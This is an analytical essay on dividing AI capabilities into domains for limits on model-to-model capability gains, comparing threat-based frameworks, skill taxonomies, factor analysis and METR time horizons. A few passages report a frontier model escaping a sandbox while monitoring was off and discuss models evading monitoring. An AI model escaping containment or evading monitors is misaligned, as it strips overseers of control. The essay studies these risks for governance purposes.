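- **Severe:** the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
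- **Net new:** nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those actors using existing tools without frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can remedy it.

Biological weapons passed and persuasion didn't. OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit the criteria and that many of them need solutions from society as a whole, but it gave no verdict test by test. The reasoning might go like this:

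| Test | Biological weapons | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A model helps a novice to make a known biological threat | A model helps to run campaigns that change how large numbers of people vote or behave |
| Measurable | Largely: OpenAI tests for help at five stages, from the idea to the release | Doubtful: changing one person's mind in a test may say little about changing a society |
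| Severe | Yes: a dangerous new agent could kill millions | Doubtful: it is hard to trace thousands of deaths to a campaign |
| Net new | Yes, if the novice could not have succeeded with the tools of 2021 | Partly: propaganda is old, but cheap personal persuasion on a huge scale is not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: society has few safeguards once such an agent spreads | Usually not: there is often time to respond, although an election result is hard to reverse |

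Persuasion could pass under slightly different rules. Lowering the severity threshold would help, as would dropping the last test, which counts against any harm that builds up slowly, however large it becomes. The Frontier Governance Framework sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, far lower than the Preparedness Framework does.

OpenAI thinks nuclear risks are probably much more severe than radiological ones, but it has moved both to its research list. One reason is that physical barriers, such as the need for fissile material, remain high. Another is that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This second reason limits what OpenAI can measure, but it doesn't make the area less dangerous. A step limit has to leave out such areas too, since nobody can cap a gain they can't measure, but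 whoever draws up a partition should record them. Government laboratories may be able to test some of them.

### Areas added and removed

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list without making it a Research Category. That September, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework, though it still describes research on manipulation as a severe risk as nascent and its own threshold as exploratory. The two companies seem to disagree less about the evidence than about what to do when it is poor. OpenAI wanted good tests before tracking the area, while Google DeepMind was willing to list it first and develop the tests later.

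In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to OpenAI's decision not to track persuasion. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but argued that this did not excuse the company from tracking the risk. Legal requirements later led OpenAI to include manipulation as one of the four areas in its Frontier Governance Framework. Unlike the other three, manipulation has no capability tiers. OpenAI argues that watching for misuse after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

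That argument matters for a step limit because, if a harm depends mostly on who uses a model and how widely, the gain in capability from one model to the next may predict the harm poorly. A company could reasonably monitor influence operations and still decline to set a numerical limit on how much more persuasive its next model may be. Google DeepMind's threshold may offer a middle course, because it is based on whether a model can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in specified high-stakes settings. Testers could measure gains in that narrower ability, even if they couldn't predict the effect on an election.

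Developers also divide autonomy differently. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* lists the company's four original domains in 2024 as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. By April 2026, Google DeepMind had merged its domains for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) and AI research, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI instead split its autonomy category in 2025 because it considered the threats within it distinct and used different tests for them. It began tracking self-improvement, and moved long-range autonomy and the ability to survive and replicate to its research list.

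Anthropic has also divided its thresholds more finely. In March 2025 it set separate thresholds for automating entry-level AI research and for dramatically accelerating AI progress, and added one for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. In May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat model. Changes like these can alter what counts as a step, so a partition needs rules for making them.

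### What a threat adds to a limit

A developer may not know what to do about a 22-point gain in "reasoning". A gain in a model's ability to help novices make pathogens is much easier to act on, because the threat model shows why the domain exists, which experts can judge the result, and what kind of precaution would help.

OpenAI's responses differ by category for this reason. When a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology, the company requires tighter security and safeguards against misuse before release. In cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, "High" requires only the tighter security. Google DeepMind similarly recommends stronger protection against theft for a model that can automate AI research than for one that gives substantial help with cyberattacks, because anyone who stole the research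 model could use it to build far more capable systems.

In August 2026, early evidence suggested that OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold in one of these categories, cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response, which was also partly a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold. It put Astra's training and testing under its strictest security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra that involved tools. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

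Most of these measures suit a model that might break into computer systems. A jump in biology would have called for others, such as stricter controls on who could ask about pathogens. A step limit could apply the same responses earlier, after a large gain that still left the model below the threshold. OpenAI's prescribed response to a Critical result is to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards, so a step limit would also need milder responses for gains that turn out to be harmless.

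### Where the boundaries fail

Different threats can depend on the same abilities. The Forum gives a software engineering benchmark as a test of autonomy, but a model that writes better software may also be better at hacking and AI research. Another of its examples, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in one set of questions. Google DeepMind says that assessing risk necessarily involves abilities that cut across its domains, such as reasoning and tool use. A single improvement could therefore breach several limits, and someone counting breaches might mistake one large advance for several.

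The overlap can also affect which safeguards apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only category whose thresholds trigger safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and long-range autonomy might escape its sandbox or evade monitoring, which would weaken the company's control over every other risk. But a model that does much of a company's AI research might have similar opportunities without being an exceptional hacker. If testers classify an ability as AI research rather than hacking, weaker safeguards may apply.

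A threat-based partition covers only harms that somebody has imagined, so a jump in other capabilities may go unmeasured. A developer can also list a threat and still misjudge how close its model is to posing it. The framework OpenAI published in April 2025 described models bypassing sandboxes and monitoring, more than a year before its own models broke out of a sandbox. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that Pachocki said monitoring wasn't running on the escaped model because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

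Tests built around a threshold make this kind of mistake easier. Their purpose is to settle whether a model has reached a particular level, so their tasks tend to be about as difficult as that level requires. Suppose the threshold is an underlying ability of 70 and every task has a difficulty of 70. On the S-shaped curve used for composite indices, with a slope of 0.2, three models that each gain 20 points of ability would get very different results:

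| Gain in underlying ability | Old test score | New test score | Measured step |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 30 to 50 | 0.03% | 1.8% | 1.8 points |
| From 60 to 80 | 12% | 88% | 76 points |
| From 90 to 110 | 98.2% | 99.97% | 1.8 points |

Only the middle model would exceed a limit of 15 points. The first has halved its distance from the threshold, but its score has barely changed. The last was already above the threshold and has moved much further above it, which could matter a great deal in a domain where models can already do serious harm.

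Real tests contain tasks of varying difficulty, so they are seldom this bad, but Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem does occur in practice. After its first year with a responsible scaling policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer it had promised, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Tests can also be one-sided. OpenAI notes in its Frontier Governance Framework that some tests can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove that it has.

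Extra levels, such as OpenAI's three tiers for hacking and Google DeepMind's tracked levels, provide more points of reference, but a model can still advance a long way between two of them. Google DeepMind also has a rule that partly resembles a step trigger. The company compares a later version of a model with the last fully assessed version, and assesses it again if a material gain could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. The comparison uses general benchmarks and, optionally, lighter versions of the tests for each threat. For a per-domain limit, the tests for each threat would have to be compulsory and include tasks well below and well above the threshold. A company's list of threats may therefore be more useful for this purpose than its current tests.

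### Limiting AI research above all

Some people would make the list much shorter. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note on how governments might manage advanced AI, argues that the most worrying ability is AI research, including chip design. According to the note, progress could become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that work. Systems that people can't control might then quickly replace ones that they can, new technologies would leave little time to respond, and a small lead over rivals could become decisive.

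The proposal would restrict large training runs only if they aim to produce AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep developing other kinds of AI, including systems for cancer screening and forecasting. Forethought expects this to meet less resistance from industry and to give excluded countries less reason to race. It also thinks the rule could be enforced without an exact definition of the banned ability, much as fraud is illegal even though no law lists every form of it.

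This argument matters especially for a step limit, because a jump in AI research can make the next steps in biology, hacking and everything else larger or more frequent, whereas a jump in biology makes one kind of harm more likely. If only one domain could have a limit, AI research would be a strong candidate. OpenAI gives a similar reason for tracking self-improvement, saying that new abilities and risks could emerge faster than its oversight can identify them.

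But a model can become dangerous in the wrong hands before it meets OpenAI's definition of full automation of AI research. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated as Critical in any category, and that the category was cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Cybersecurity came first partly because OpenAI's definition of "Critical" describes very different achievements in hacking and in AI research. Even so, a limit on AI research ability alone would not have measured Astra's gain in hacking.

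Steps in AI research are also hard to measure. One of OpenAI's two indicators for the Critical level is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and by the time it appears, the large steps have already happened. Its leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is hard to test for. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its own threshold for AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

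Forethought concedes that its approach must cover every sufficiently dangerous ability, and that outsiders might turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with extra training. The need to cover every such ability is a reason to add domains. Hacking and biological weapons are the strongest candidates after AI research, because they can cause severe harm without first speeding up AI progress, and developers already have threat models and tests to build on. A list of these three domains would still be short. It would need the tightest limit on AI research only if testers could measure gains there early enough to act on them.

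## Dividing by skill

Whoever draws up a partition can start by measuring what the model can do in general, instead of imagining harms. A skill is an ability that many tasks draw on, such as planning, memory or quantitative reasoning. A partition by skill would set a limit for each one, whether or not anyone had connected it with a particular harm. Psychologists have spent more than a century dividing human intelligence this way. AI researchers have borrowed both their theories and their statistical methods, and the two can produce very different lists of skills.

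### Ten areas from human psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the breadth and depth of a well-educated adult's abilities. It takes ten broad areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing the results of many human ability tests. Each area is worth 10% of the total score, divided among narrower abilities. Long-term memory storage, for example, has 4 points for linking pieces of information (such as remembering the name of someone you met the day before), 3 for recalling the gist of a story and 3 for recalling things exactly. The framework describes tasks rather than supplying a fixed set of questions, so a person has to judge whether a model can do them.

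With each area rescaled to a score out of 100, the results for two OpenAI models are:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 | 40 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 | 0 |
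| Visual processing | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **30** |

The total rose by 30 points, but reasoning rose by 70 and three areas didn't improve. OpenAI released several other models between these two, so the table covers more than one step. It is also old, and in August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

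The overall score is an average, so it can hide a weakness in one domain as well as a jump. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a model could score 90% with no long-term memory, and *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the same objection.

Starting from a theory has the advantage of fixing the list in advance. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody can narrow the ten areas after seeing a model's results without declaring a revision. A developer therefore couldn't quietly drop an area where its new model had improved sharply. But a theory of human minds may divide machine abilities in the wrong places. Developers already make up for missing long-term memory by giving models very long texts to work from, and for unreliable recall by connecting them to search tools. A model's memory score might stay at zero while the system as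 a whole became much better at work that requires remembering things.

### Scales for questions and for models

The ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) project rates questions before it rates models. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) describes its 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, meaning the question makes no such demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions using written rubrics, and its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those a group of people agreed on.

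The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes how to turn a model's answers into a score for one ability:

1. Sort the questions by how much of the ability they demand.
2. At each level, leave out questions that make a higher demand on any other ability, so that failures are more likely to come from this one.
3. Plot the share of questions the model answers correctly at each level and fit an S-shaped curve.
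4. Find the level at which the curve passes 50%. This is the ability score.

A model with a score of 4 in logical reasoning should therefore solve about half of the level-4 questions. If its successor scores 4.6, the step is 0.6 of a level. Adding other models to the comparison changes neither score, an advantage over an index that estimates all models' capabilities together. Adding easy questions shouldn't change the scores much either, though it would raise an ordinary average.

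Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models and found that each was stronger in some abilities than others. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 did better at logic and mathematics, and also at picking out relevant information and understanding what people think. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the version of the study published in *Nature* in 2026, adds that newer models are generally better than older ones, but not at everything.

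These profiles can predict results on new questions, which is good evidence that the scales measure something real. Given one question that GPT-4o answered correctly and one that it got wrong, the method gives the first a higher chance of success about 88% of the time, according to the ADeLe Team, and about 85% when the questions come from unfamiliar tasks. The method is weaker at the top of the scales. Only 51 questions remain at the highest level of quantitative reasoning after the filtering in the second step. The team acknowledges that much stronger models have appeared since it built the first version. A step limit would need many more hard questions to measure them.

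Assigning existing tests to skill domains by their names would be a mistake. The ADeLe Team compared the skills that the designers of 14 benchmarks said they measured with the skills that the questions required, according to the ratings. The two lists did not overlap at all for nine of the benchmarks, including one called "Reasoning". The highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, uses a simpler scheme, the AI Capability Indicators, which covers nine human abilities: language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Each ability has five levels, and the highest is full human equivalence. Experts rate AI by comparing the evidence with written descriptions of the levels. The published ratings cover AI as a whole rather than individual models,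 and range from level 2 to level 3.

That profile is uneven, but a scale with only five levels would miss many large steps, as capability thresholds do. The OECD designed the indicators to inform policy on work and education and has so far published them only as a beta version. They include physical abilities, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out, so they are more useful for checking a list of domains for gaps than for measuring steps.

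### Finding skills in the scores

Factor analysis tries to discover the list of skills instead of assuming one. If models that do well on one benchmark also tend to do well on another, both benchmarks may depend on a shared ability, which statisticians call a factor. A general factor is one that affects every benchmark. In the simplest version, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $j$ is:

$$z_{mj} = \lambda_j g_m + e_{mj}$$

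Here $z_{mj}$ is the standardised score, which means that scores on each benchmark have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the models. The model's level on the general factor is $g_m$, also with a variance of 1. The loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, and $e_{mj}$ is the part of the score specific to the benchmark. Since $g$ and $e$ are uncorrelated, the variance of the scores splits in two:

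$$1 = \lambda_j^2 + \operatorname{Var}(e_j)$$

With a loading of 0.9, the general factor explains $0.9^2 = 81\%$ of the variance in benchmark scores and leaves 19% unexplained. The standard deviation of the unexplained part is $\sqrt{0.19}$, or about 0.44, times that of the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a typical model is about 6.5 points away from what its general ability predicts. If the unexplained parts of two successive models' scores are unrelated, they typically differ by $15 \times \sqrt{2 \times 0.19}$, or about 9 points. This difference is added to any general gain, so it could easily determine whether a model stays within a 15-point limit.

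Some of the unexplained part is random error, and only a lasting strength on one benchmark matters for a step limit. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a fuller version of the method, called a bifactor model, which uses the answers to individual questions to separate the two.

After finding the first factor, statisticians usually look for others in the correlation that remains, and they need a rule for when to stop. Much of the disagreement about how many skills AI models have comes from the choice of stopping rule and of which models and tests to include. Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 2023, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found a single general factor in 2024. More recently, Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, and Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found one.

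| Study | Models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues, 2026 | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Zhu, 2026 | 96 (some are the same model at different settings) | 12 | 1 |

In most studies, the first factor is nevertheless large. Ruan and colleagues found in 2024 that a similar measure, the first principal component, explained about 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). When Zhu extracted three factors for comparison, the first still accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance.

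Burnham's 2025 article for Epoch AI, *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness*, also found a second dimension, which he named after Anthropic's Claude models. The name suggests that it may reflect one company's habits as much as a basic division of intelligence. The ADeLe Team adds that he used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, so other skills had little chance to appear.

Zhu also tested whether the smaller factors improved predictions. He hid a model's score on one of four benchmarks of professional or agentic work and predicted it from the other eleven. A plain average explained 77% of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The advantage disappeared with a different family of prediction methods, though those methods fitted the data less well. Models do seem to differ in more than general ability, but these benchmarks don't separate the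 remaining differences into distinct skills that could each have a limit.

### Do the gains rise together?

The correlations above are between score levels, but a step limit applies to changes in scores from one model to the next. So even if most scores reflect one general factor, one or two skill domains may not be enough. Testers who measured only a few skills could be wrong to assume that the rest had moved with them.

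Levels can correlate simply because everything improves with time. Suppose a company releases six models with these invented scores:

| Model | Coding | Gain | Biology | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | – | 10 | – |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| 3 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 20 |
| 4 | 55 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| 6 | 80 | 20 | 65 | 5 |

The levels have a correlation of 0.94, so a factor analysis would find one strong general factor, but the gains have a correlation of −1. Whenever one skill jumps, the other barely moves, so a tester who measured only coding would miss every jump in biology.

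In the real data, Pimpale and colleagues found that release date alone explained at least 91% of the variance in the first principal component among the leading models of each period. Epoch AI reports that its Epoch Capabilities Index has continued to rise, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

Zhu therefore subtracted from each score the part that release date could predict and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, which is still well over half, though the uncertainty is large (the 95% interval for the fall runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points). This is the best evidence for using few domains. However, the analysis compares models from the same period, when a large, expensive model will often beat a small, cheap one at nearly everything. It does not compare each model with its predecessor, as a step limit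 would.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) provides data for a more direct check. Amin collected the scores of 34 models from ten companies on two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, and GPQA Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The correlation between scores on the two benchmarks is 0.72. We can also compare each model with the next one from the same company in his table, which gives 23 steps if GPT-5.4 is counted only at its standard setting. Across these steps, the correlation between gains in coding and gains in science is only about 0.3.

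Two of the steps are almost mirror images:

| OpenAI models | Gain in coding | Gain in science | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 8.1 | 19.7 | 13.9 |
| o3-mini to o3 | 19.8 | 8.0 | 13.9 |

Both would stay within a 15-point limit on the average. If each skill had its own limit, the first would exceed the limit in science and the second would exceed it in coding.

The correlation of 0.3 is based on 23 steps, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.6. Developers reported most of the scores themselves, and the table lists small models next to large ones, so some models are not real successors to the ones listed before them. Random error also weakens a correlation between gains more than a correlation between scores, because each gain contains the errors in two scores and much less of the long-term trend.

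Uneven gains can also come from the tests. If a model already solves nearly all the easy problems, any further improvement will appear mostly on the hard ones. *CurveShift* (Meng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this explains most of the apparent shift towards harder tasks in METR's time-horizon data. In a second analysis, covering 66 models and 1,055 competitive programming problems, the paper estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone and used it to predict success on the hard ones. Models released since September 2024 solved about 25% of the hard problems, compared with a predicted 18%. One general ability therefore explained most of the progress but not all of it, even within a single kind of programming.

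Companies also differ in how much their science scores tend to rise for each point gained in coding. Amin calculated 1.15 points for Google and 0.23 for DeepSeek. At those rates, a 15-point gain in coding would go with a gain in science of about 17 points at Google but only 3 or 4 at DeepSeek. This fivefold difference depends on a handful of models, and leaving out Gemini 2.0 Flash, the oldest of Google's five, reduces Google's figure to about 0.57. The margin of error in predicting one skill from the other may be more useful. Amin's 95% interval for a science score, given the coding score, is 16 points either way, so a tester who measured only coding could easily miss a breach of a 15-point limit in science.

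Even a perfect correlation between skills in past models wouldn't guarantee the same pattern in the next one. A developer can buy training data for one skill, or reward a model for succeeding at it. It may also be able to improve one skill without retraining the model. In Amin's table, GPT-5.4 scores 84.2 in science at its standard setting and 92.0 when it uses more computing power to answer, while its coding score is 77.2 at both. Artificial Analysis found another uneven improvement in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4 on a test that rewards knowledge and penalises wrong guesses. Most of the gain came from knowing more, with only a modest improvement in hallucination (making up answers).

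Factor analysis also misses capabilities that no model has yet, which are the ones a step limit most needs to cover. As the ADeLe Team explains, a capability that every model lacks doesn't contribute to the differences between models, so it can't appear as a factor. For example, GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on long-term memory storage. An analysis of similar models would give no reason to make memory a domain, and the first model to acquire it could make a huge advance that nobody measured. Theory is a better guide here because it can include such skills.

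The correlations can still help testers drop a benchmark that nearly duplicates another, or notice that a new model doesn't fit the usual pattern and deserves a closer look. But they don't justify replacing separate limits with one or two general ones.

### Early warning, and skills in combination

Skill domains are attractive mainly because they are broad. A large gain in planning could make a model better at fraud, hacking, running a laboratory or something that no threat model covers, and one set of planning tests might detect that gain. Skill tests could also give developers early warning and time to prepare, since a model may become much better at logical reasoning well before it knows enough virology to help anyone make a pathogen. Many of the tests can use harmless questions, so outside researchers could run them without handling dangerous information.

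Skill scores are less useful for judging when a particular harm becomes possible. Hendrycks and colleagues separately define "Pandemic AI", which could engineer and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack critical infrastructure. They note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before AGI. A model could therefore be very dangerous while its skill profile still had large gaps.

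Harmful tasks may also need several skills at once. Suppose a task has four stages, which depend on finding information, planning, writing code and noticing mistakes. The model must complete every stage, and its success at one doesn't affect its chances at the others. If it succeeds at each stage with probability $p$, it completes the whole task with probability $p^4$:

| Success rate at each stage | Success rate for the whole task |
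|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in each skill would be within a limit of 20 points per skill, but the model would complete the whole task almost four times as often. This doesn't look alarming in percentage points, because the whole task gains 18 points while each skill gains 20. But another 20 points in each skill adds 42 points to the whole task. Small improvements in the skills start to produce larger ones in the whole task once $4p^3$ exceeds 1, at a $p$ of about 0.63.

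Tighter limits would help, but choosing them is hard. The success rate for a task with $n$ such stages will at most double if each stage's success rate grows by no more than a factor of $2^{1/n}$. That allows a stage's rate to rise from 0.5 to about 0.59 in a four-stage task, but only to about 0.54 in a ten-stage task. A limit strict enough for the ten-stage task would hold up many harmless improvements, while one suited to the four-stage task would be too loose for longer tasks. Real stages also aren't independent, since a model that plans well may need to write less code, and one that notices its mistakes can try again. Someone dividing capabilities by skill would therefore also need to test some tasks from beginning to end.

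## Dividing by task family

Another way to divide capabilities is by whole tasks, grouped into families. A task family is a set of similar test tasks that share a setting, tools and a scoring method, and differ mainly in difficulty. Testers can give a model a network to break into, rather than infer from its planning and coding scores whether it could do so. METR has developed this approach furthest, mainly for software work.

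### How to build a family

To create a family of network attack tasks, testers could build a closed network with deliberate flaws, hide a file on one machine, and give the model a command line and the usual tools of a security professional. The model succeeds if it retrieves the file. An easy version might have one machine with a well-known flaw, and a hard one might have ten machines with unpublished flaws. The testers then time professionals on the same tasks to measure each version's difficulty in minutes or hours.

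Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assembled METR's original 170 tasks from three suites:

| Suite | Tasks | Human time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Pick the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Work out how to convert data from one format to another |
| RE-Bench | 7 | About 8 hours | Open-ended engineering for machine-learning research |

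Each HCAST task has instructions, starting materials such as code or data, and a program that scores the result. In one family, the tasks are to make crosswords of different sizes. A model that can make one crossword can often make another, so METR gives each task less weight if its family is large. Otherwise, twenty crossword tasks would count as much as twenty unrelated tasks.

The human times come mostly from paid professionals, who made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in total. METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. It uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

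METR's task families are too small to serve as domains, because two or three tasks can't reliably measure how far a new model has advanced. The 97 HCAST tasks belong to 46 families, or about two tasks each, and a later suite has about 230 tasks in 80 families, according to *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. Someone dividing capabilities into domains would therefore combine related families, such as all those that involve attacking networks, and use the original families to weight the tasks within each domain.

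### From task length to time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that it is predicted to finish half the time. To find it, METR has the model attempt each task about six times and fits a curve to the results. A standard form is:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $p(t)$ is a model's chance of finishing a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the chance is one half. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same S-shaped curve, but it estimates a task's difficulty from models' results instead of from how long the task takes people.

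The choice of 50% is a compromise. Someone who depends on a model would want a much higher success rate, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort it. METR also reports 80% horizons, which Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly a fifth as long. That ratio implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6, which gives these success rates:

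| Human time for the task | Horizon of 2 hours | Horizon of 4 hours | Horizon of 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 77% | 86% | 92% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 65% | 77% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 35% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 8% | 14% | 23% |

Doubling the horizon from two hours to four raises the success rate on tasks of any given length by at most about 15 percentage points. A limit of one doubling may therefore be stricter than it sounds. But success rates on the longest tasks rise the most in relative terms, and those tasks may be the ones that matter for a serious attack.

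A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, and the model often finishes much sooner. A model can't reach a 1,000-hour horizon by solving 1,000 one-hour problems, because METR counts only work that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces.

### A limit of one doubling

If the horizon goes from $h_{\text{old}}$ to $h_{\text{new}}$, the step in doublings is:

$$\text{step} = \log_2 \frac{h_{\text{new}}}{h_{\text{old}}}$$

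A rise from 2 to 8 hours is therefore two doublings. A limit of one doubling for network attacks might read:

> If a model's 50% time horizon for network attacks is more than twice that of the last fully assessed model, the developer may not release it or use it for AI research until an outside evaluator confirms that the required safeguards are in place. The evaluator must test both models on the same tasks, with the same tools and budget, and calculate both time horizons from the same human completion times.

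Real models would have exceeded a similar limit for software. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. That is a step of about 1.3 doublings.

Such steps will be common if the trend continues. Horizons used to double every seven months, but by November 2026 they were doubling about every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). At that rate, a developer that releases a model every six months would gain about 1.7 doublings each time, so even a typical model would breach the limit.

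### Is every doubling the same size?

If METR's human times are all too long by the same factor, levels measured in hours will be too long by that factor, but steps measured in doublings will be unaffected, because the factor cancels out of the ratio between the two horizons.

This matters because the human times are very uncertain. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

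The error doesn't cancel if it is larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule this out, because stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks. If an evaluator timed contractors for the old model's tests and experienced maintainers for the new model's, the difference between the two groups could change the measured step by two to four doublings. The rule above therefore requires the same human times for both models.

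Doublings can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises, or 3.3 doublings. A weak model could breach a limit of one doubling with a fairly small improvement. The leading models are now well past the flat stretch in software, but may not be in other domains.

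Units are an even bigger problem in domains that aren't measured by task length. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models design AI experiments and interpret the results. It uses eight open-ended research problems, and a separate coding agent writes the code so that the model's own coding ability doesn't affect the result. A model that matches the best human expert's score using half as much computing power for experiments has a "compute multiplier" of 2. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025. Their final scores on the same problems have doubled only every 14.6 months.

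Over six months, the multiplier rises by two doublings and the score by about 0.4. A limit of one doubling would therefore stop a typical model if the rule used the multiplier, but let it pass if the rule used the score. Someone setting limits for several domains needs to know how fast each measure normally rises and what a doubling of it would let someone do.

### Horizons in other domains

METR extended the method beyond its own tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It found similar exponential growth in other domains but very different horizons. In an early version of the comparison, when the software horizon was about an hour and a half, the horizons for science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding and self-driving were in about the same range, while the horizon for operating a computer through its ordinary interface was roughly a hundredth as long.

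A hundredfold gap is about 6.6 doublings. At seven months per doubling, computer use would take nearly four years to reach the level software had already reached. But it might catch up much faster if better tools or more suitable training removed one common obstacle, and a limit on software alone would not cover that advance. So the comparison supports separate limits, even though the long-term growth rates were similar. It doesn't show how large the limits should be, because domains can grow at similar rates over several years and still advance by very different amounts between any two models.

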